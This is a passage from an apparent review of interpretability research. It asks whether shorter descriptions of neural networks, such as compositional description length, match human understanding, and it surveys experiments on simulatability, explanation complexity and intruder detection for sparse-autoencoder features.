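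On a second task, a small network was given two pairs of vectors and had to decide whether the pairs were alike, meaning that the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Linear maps worked less well in the network's third layer, which would normally suggest that the relevant variables were harder to find there. The difference between layers vanished when nonlinear maps were used.

The maps showed signs of memorising. When Sutter and colleagues tested one on names it had not seen in training, its accuracy was low. An online code like Voita and Titov's would presumably penalise such a map, because what it learned from some names would not help it encode others. But other maps did generalise to new test inputs, and Sutter and colleagues can't yet explain why. They compare the problem to the earlier debate over probes, which they say was never resolved, and advise choosing the map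 case by case. Linear maps are reasonable if there is reason to believe the features are linear. Otherwise, researchers have to trade the map's accuracy against its complexity without a principled rule.

### Counting the cost of interpretation

The fullest reply to these objections is in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, which includes the map in the total. Its compositional description length has two parts:

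$$L=L^{\text{rep}}+L^{\text{int}}.$$

Representation complexity, $L^{\text{rep}}$, is the number of bits needed to describe a network's parts and how they connect. Interpretation complexity, $L^{\text{int}}$, is the number of bits needed to say how those parts correspond to terms a person understands. Replacing linear parts with nonlinear ones might shorten the first description and lengthen the second. The second description must be detailed enough to reconstruct what each part does within a chosen tolerance, so calling a part "a mathematical function" would not be enough, even though it is true and short.

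Suppose we rewrite a network as a different set of parts without changing what it computes. The parsimony criterion says that the new version gives a shorter total exactly when

$$L^{\text{rep}}_{\text{old}}-L^{\text{rep}}_{\text{new}}\;\ge\;L^{\text{int}}_{\text{new}}-L^{\text{int}}_{\text{old}},$$

counting a tie as acceptable. In other words, the bits saved on the parts must at least cover any bits added to their interpretation.

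The paper uses the example of a classifier that receives 64 numbers and identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. Each weight takes 8 bits to describe, and each part or connection takes 16.

| Version | Bits for connections and parts | Bits for weights | $L^{\text{rep}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large matrix | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour parts that share information | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 |
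| Separate animal and colour parts | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |

In the second version, the colour part also receives information from the animal pathway. Cutting this connection removes eight weights and one wire, which saves 80 bits. The paper argues that separating the parts doesn't make them harder to interpret, so the criterion favours the third version. This is plausible, but the paper assigns no number to $L^{\text{int}}$. If the new colour part took 100 more bits to explain, the criterion would favour the second version.

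To avoid measuring $L^{\text{int}}$ every time, the paper proposes a comonotonic code, which ranks networks in the same order as their interpretation complexity. With such a code, any rewriting that shortens $L^{\text{rep}}$ satisfies the criterion. A lower $L^{\text{rep}}$ implies that $L^{\text{int}}$ has not risen, so the left side of the inequality is at least zero and the right side is at most zero.

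The guarantee that shortening a description never makes it harder to interpret is correct. But it assumes that shorter descriptions are never harder to interpret, which is what a sceptic would want to see shown. The paper acknowledges that the code in its example is not comonotonic, so the guarantee doesn't apply there. The total is also only an upper bound on the length of the shortest explanation, so lowering it doesn't necessarily shorten that explanation.

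The framework mainly helps by showing where the disagreement lies. Parameter decomposition and sparse training mostly reduce $L^{\text{rep}}$, which researchers can compute. Sutter and colleagues' arbitrary maps and the unfamiliar language of waves fall under $L^{\text{int}}$, which the paper says researchers have explored less.

### Explanatory optimism

The case for expecting a comonotonic code to exist rests on the weak principle of explanatory optimism, a conjecture by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system if its knowledge is not too complex in kind. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* adds the intuition that the regularities a network uses to solve a task often match the concepts people use for it. If so, a researcher could give short codes to networks with properties such as sparsity or hierarchy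 and expect the shorter descriptions to be easier to understand.

The results described earlier support the conjecture unevenly. The autoencoder with the shortest description of handwritten digits represented them as pen strokes, which people recognise at once. The network that learned modular addition used waves, which researchers understood only after working out its method, so this may be a difficult language rather than a counterexample. The conjecture also covers only the "most important" behaviour.

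The paper argues that if a network has no simpler interpretation, we will learn this when the search for a shorter description under a comonotonic code fails. But a search can also fail because the method is weak, as DeMoss and colleagues' experiments with different compressors suggest.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat simplicity as one of several explanatory virtues, along with accuracy. They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. If a network chose the same move in every chess position as a program that searches every possible game, the program would be a short, behaviourally faithful explanation of the network. It would almost certainly not be explanatorily faithful,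 because no network could carry out that search.

Requiring explanatory faithfulness rules out short programs unrelated to the network's own computation, but a faithful description can still be in a language that people find hard to read. Researchers would need to know which descriptions people find difficult before they could build a code that ranks them by that difficulty.

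## Whether people understand simpler models better

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) notes that researchers usually measure the complexity of a list of rules by counting the rules and their conditions. It describes the idea that simpler rules are easier to understand as "typically unchallenged". Several experiments have tested such ideas, mostly with small models and written rules rather than parts of neural networks.

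### Working through a model by hand

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a strict standard called simulatability. A model meets this standard if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the prediction in a reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but Lipton argues that human capacity is so limited that people's answers can differ by only a few orders of magnitude.

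By this standard, no type of model is automatically interpretable. Lipton argues that a linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network, although people often call the first three types interpretable and neural networks uninterpretable.

A model's size can also differ greatly from the work needed to use it. A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions about an input, in which each answer determines the next question. If every path through the tree has ten questions, the tree contains 1,023 questions, but a person has to answer only ten to get a prediction. A linear model with 1,000 inputs is about as big, but every prediction uses all 1,000 weights. Lipton therefore suggests two kinds of simulatability, one based on a model's total size and one based on the computation needed for a prediction.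 The same distinction applies to Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition, which shortens the account of a single token but not necessarily that of the whole model.

A weaker standard, decomposability, requires only that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. This is closer to what researchers want from a network's components, but Lipton warns that such explanations can be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes age and weakened immunity. The explanation of one part can therefore be short and still depend on the other parts.

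### Two kinds of simple model

In *ML interpretability* (2024), the philosopher Tim Räz doubts that a single scale of simplicity could capture what makes models understandable. He compares linear models with small decision trees, which computer scientists regard as highly interpretable. He asks how well a person can grasp the function a model computes, and mostly leaves aside its inner workings.

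In a linear model, each input makes a separate contribution, and changing an input by one unit has the same effect everywhere. So someone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at every other point. But people can't infer a tree's output in one region of inputs from its output in another. They understand a tree from the top down, by seeing how its tests divide the possible inputs. Small trees are generally not linear, continuous or monotone, so none of these properties can explain why people understand both kinds of model.

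Räz finds four things that make a model harder to understand: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves for single inputs, and more complicated interactions between inputs. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. A small decision tree may combine several inputs in every prediction and still be easy to follow, because each step is a yes-or-no question. A generalised additive model, which adds up one curve for each input, has no interactions, but its curves can have almost any shape. Räz concludes that it may be impossible to give every model a single degree of interpretability.

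Description length puts all models on one scale, but whoever designs the code has to choose how many bits an interaction is worth compared with an extra input. A similar choice is explicit in multivariate adaptive regression splines, a method Räz discusses that combines features of linear models and trees. Its complexity penalty adds a term for the number of variables to a term for the number of splits, and Räz finds no theoretical justification for the balance between the two. Braun and colleagues' parameter α, which sets how much a unit of rank counts relative to naming a component, poses the same problem.

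Räz thinks we can say clearly what makes some models easier to understand than others within a single class, and he doesn't conclude that interpretability is ill-defined. If he is right, a complexity score is more trustworthy for comparing two SAEs of the same design than for comparing an SAE with a circuit.

### Predicting a model's output

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model had either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight, and participants saw either its predictions alone or its formula as well. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models' rounded predictions agreed on nearly all the apartments,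 so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

The researchers measured three outcomes separately: how well people could predict the model's output, whether they noticed its mistakes, and how well they used its advice. They measured the first by asking participants to guess each output before seeing it. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input formula guessed most accurately. A second experiment with lower prices confirmed this. The result supports the idea that shorter descriptions are easier to understand, at least in Sharkey and colleagues' sense of being able to predict behaviour.

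However, people who saw the eight-input formula guessed worse than people who saw no formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but the pattern appeared in both experiments. An accurate description may therefore be worse than none if it is too long, and even eight terms may be too many.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared several kinds of complexity in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. Participants answered questions using rules about which foods or medicines suited an imaginary alien. A rule might recommend dairy or vegetables in certain weather and moods. The analysis included 367 of the 900 people recruited, and the others were excluded mainly because they failed the practice questions. The table shows, in seconds, how each change in complexity affected the time people took to answer correctly.

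| Change to the rules | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more item in each recommendation | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| One more new concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Leaving the new concepts unnamed | −13.0 | −7.9 |

Adding new concepts and naming them each had statistically significant effects for both foods and medicines. Length had significant effects for only one of them, and repetition had no significant effect for either. Adding a new concept slowed people about as much as adding five or six lines, so a word count would be a poor guide to how long an explanation takes to use.

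The last row is a problem for description length. Participants were slower when recurring conditions had names, even though naming something that recurs is a standard way to compress a text. For example, if the condition "calm or nodding and sunny" appears in three rules, it takes up 15 words. Defining a one-word name for it takes six words and using the name three times takes three more, for a total of nine. Lage and colleagues had expected names to make participants faster. They suggest that names may make the rules harder to scan, and that highlighting might help.

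Another possible reason is that every question involved a different alien, so participants used each new concept only briefly. Similarly, a definition in a two-part code shortens the total description only if it is used often enough to save more than its own length. Someone who used the same concept in hundreds of questions might benefit from having a name for it, but the experiment did not test this.

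Familiar concepts may also be easier to use than new ones. Lage and colleagues cite the string CIAFBINSA, which is easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA, three items instead of nine letters, but only if the reader already knows the abbreviations. They also cite a 2016 study by Schmid and colleagues, in which people were sometimes faster with intermediate concepts they recognised. These effects are part of interpretation complexity, discussed in the previous section, because they depend on what the reader already knows.

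None of the changes in the table significantly affected how often people answered correctly. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think this is why the extra difficulty led to slower answers rather than more wrong ones. The type of question mattered more. In the experiments on length, deciding whether an answer would change if the situation changed took 14 to 21 seconds longer than working out a recommendation, about as much time as 14 to 18 extra lines added. People also made more mistakes on these questions. How hard an explanation is to use therefore depends on what the reader wants to do with it, which a single description length cannot reflect.

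### Noticing a model's mistakes

To test whether people notice a model's errors, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Their formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom, so it values this apartment at $700,000 more than one of the same size with a single bathroom. People who could see the formula had all the information they needed to spot the problem, but in the first two experiments they corrected the inflated price less than people who could not see the formula.

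The third experiment found no such difference. Its participants had estimated the price of every apartment before they learned about the model, which may have led them to notice the odd ones. The fourth experiment, which used only the two-input model and had 800 new participants, found the difference again. When a message warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, seeing the formula no longer had a significant effect. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment.

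These results are more about whether people see a description than about its length, and the number of inputs seemed to make little difference to how well people detected errors. But they do show that even a two-term formula, which people can use to predict a model's output, may not help them notice when the output is wrong. A more careful reader can use the formula to find errors, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did when they worked out which apartments it would overprice. Gao and colleagues similarly used a circuit to predict when a model would close a list wrongly.

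### Using a model well

On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model's predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people to follow a simple, visible model more closely than a complex, hidden one, but found no significant difference in any of the three experiments that tested this. In the first, people reported slightly more confidence in the simple model, by 0.25 on a five-point scale, but did not follow it significantly more closely.

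The third experiment also measured the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the model's. If someone's first estimate is $1.0 million, the model predicts $1.4 million, and the final estimate is $1.2 million, the weight is 0.5. The weight also did not differ significantly between the simple visible model and the complex hidden one. In the first two experiments, participants with any of the models estimated ordinary prices better than participants without one, so having the prediction seems to have helped whether or not they could see how the model computed it.

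Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested how well people could use explanations to choose the better of two models. They showed 796 people bar charts of the inputs that mattered most to each of two models of Airbnb prices, one trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. Participants had to pick the more accurate model, which was always the New York one because the test used New York listings.

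The charts showed between 1 and 19 inputs, and the number of inputs had no detectable effect on people's choices. The importance scores in the charts came from ridge or lasso regression, which are simple linear models; from SHAP, which assigns each input a share of a prediction; or from random numbers used as a placebo. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The sparse data included eight extra inputs, most of them categories.

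| Data | Random numbers | Ridge | Lasso | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 49.5 | 55.1 | 54.1 | 52.6 |
| Sparse | 60.2 | 46.7 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Both | 54.8 | 50.9 | 54.2 | 61.6 |

Random scores contain no information, so 60.2% is surprisingly high. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants chose the model with the smaller displayed error, which was the right choice in six of the ten sparse examples. On dense data, all three real explanations were within six points of the placebo. Dinu and colleagues regard ridge as the simplest method. It did worst on sparse data, although it did best, all else equal, in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and examples.

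The experiment by Dinu and colleagues is consistent with the finding that people can predict a two-input model more easily, but it suggests that this advantage may not extend to other tasks. They acknowledge that their test was narrow, because it measured only whether a novice can tell from a ranking of inputs which of two models is more accurate.

### Preferring a simple explanation

People may also like simple explanations without understanding them better. *Explainable agency* (2024) reviews scenarios about alien diseases in which participants generally favoured simpler explanations but chose more probable ones when they had information about probability. Other studies in the review found a stronger preference for simplicity in explanations of physical systems than of social ones, and one found a general preference for more complexity.

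The kind of complexity matters for preferences too. In *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), people compared pairs of solutions to combinatorial problems and tended to prefer the simpler one. Three measures of complexity each had a separate effect on their choices. When the two solutions were equally complex, people chose the one on the right about 45% of the time. When the one on the right was one standard deviation more complex, that share fell by 5.7 to 8.8 percentage points, depending on the measure. These effects are modest, but they support Räz's view that simplicity has several dimensions.

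Sinha, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Simplicity is not as simple as you think*, compared human judgements with a complexity score for explanations of a classifier's decisions. Each explanation gives every word in a sentence a weight for its influence on the decision. The score is the entropy of these weights, which is 0 bits if one word has all the weight and 2 bits if four words share it equally.

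Three annotators compared pairs of explanations, judging which was simpler, which emphasised more appropriate words, and which was easier to make sense of. They largely agreed on which explanation was simpler, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.92 between annotators, but agreed much less on which made more sense (0.23 to 0.32). Judgements of simplicity correlated only weakly with judgements of sense (0.27) and appropriateness (0.29). The entropy score was also more strongly related to judgements of simplicity than to judgements of sense (−0.63 against −0.22).

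These figures are uncertain because they come from three annotators, and no score could closely match judgements that people disagree on. Still, entropy seems to track what people call simple better than what they find understandable. Sinha and colleagues also found that the most accurate classifiers tended to have more complex explanations, and they advise against optimising explanations for simplicity.

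### From whole models to components

It is uncertain how far these results apply to the hidden parts of a neural network. The participants worked with familiar inputs, such as bathrooms and moods, while a component's inputs are activations that nobody has labelled. The descriptions were also correct by design, but an explanation of a component may be easy to follow and still wrong, like the pruned circuits that Drori studied. The participants were mostly laypeople who spent seconds or minutes on each question, whereas Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each circuit.

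The experiments also covered a narrow range of complexity, from two inputs to eight or from two lines to ten. Lage and colleagues take it as obvious that a tree with 5,000 nodes is harder to understand than one with five. Description length might therefore predict very large differences in difficulty even if it predicts small ones badly. This would be useful for networks, where the choice may be between 200 components and millions of weights.

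But explanations of large networks may have to leave out a great deal to stay readable. In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, an essay without experiments, Sarkar (2022) argues that an explanation can contain only so much information before it overwhelms people. Explanations of the same size must therefore omit more as models grow. A page of 1,000 numbers has one number for every 67,000 weights in Bushnaq and colleagues' language model, and one for every 6.9 million in the largest Pythia model discussed above. If readers can manage only a page, an explanation may be short more because of their limits than because the network is simple.

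### Finding the odd one out

Some researchers test people on components directly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, question the assumption that an interpretable feature must have a meaning that can be stated in a few words. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell which texts activate it, even if nobody could describe it briefly.

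Their test, intruder detection, is the same kind of odd-one-out task that Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model. Each trial has four activating texts and one intruder, so guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The four activating texts come from the same tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths, and different trials use different tenths, so the test covers weak activations as well as strong ones. This partly answers Oikarinen and colleagues' objection to studies that use only the strongest examples.

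Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves on 56 features from SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. On a set of 40 features, the two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.87, though each feature had only three to five trials. Both raters were experts who knew the purpose of the test, so other people might do worse.

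They also gave the task to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ones. It mostly scored features lower than the human raters, which suggests it was not relying on convoluted patterns that people would miss. Another method, which needs less computation, uses a small model to check whether the activating texts resemble one another. Its scores matched the human ones less well (0.48).

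In another version of the test, all five texts activated the feature, but the intruder did so with a different strength. When the other four had the strongest activations and the intruder the weakest, a language model found the intruder 51% of the time. If most features were either on or off and had a single meaning, the result should have been close to 20%. A complete description of many features would therefore have to include what their strength means, which a short label can leave out.

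This experiment did not test whether sparser SAEs have features that are easier to recognise, because all four SAEs used 32 active features per token. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a hint about another part of description length, how often features are active. It applies intruder detection to features from Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Almost none of the frequently active features were clearly interpretable, so the main sample came from a band of less frequent ones. Even in that band, only 61 of 141 features scored significantly better than chance.

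In a code that records whether each feature is on or off, frequent features take more bits. A feature that is active 1% of the time takes about 0.08 bits per input, and one that is active 20% of the time takes about 0.72. The Boltz-1 result therefore fits the idea that features with shorter codes are easier to understand. The evidence is indirect, because the study's goal is to automate interpretation and people may judge the features differently. A feature's description length also includes its direction and activation strengths, not just its frequency. And a frequent feature can be easy to recognise, as one for plural nouns probably would be.
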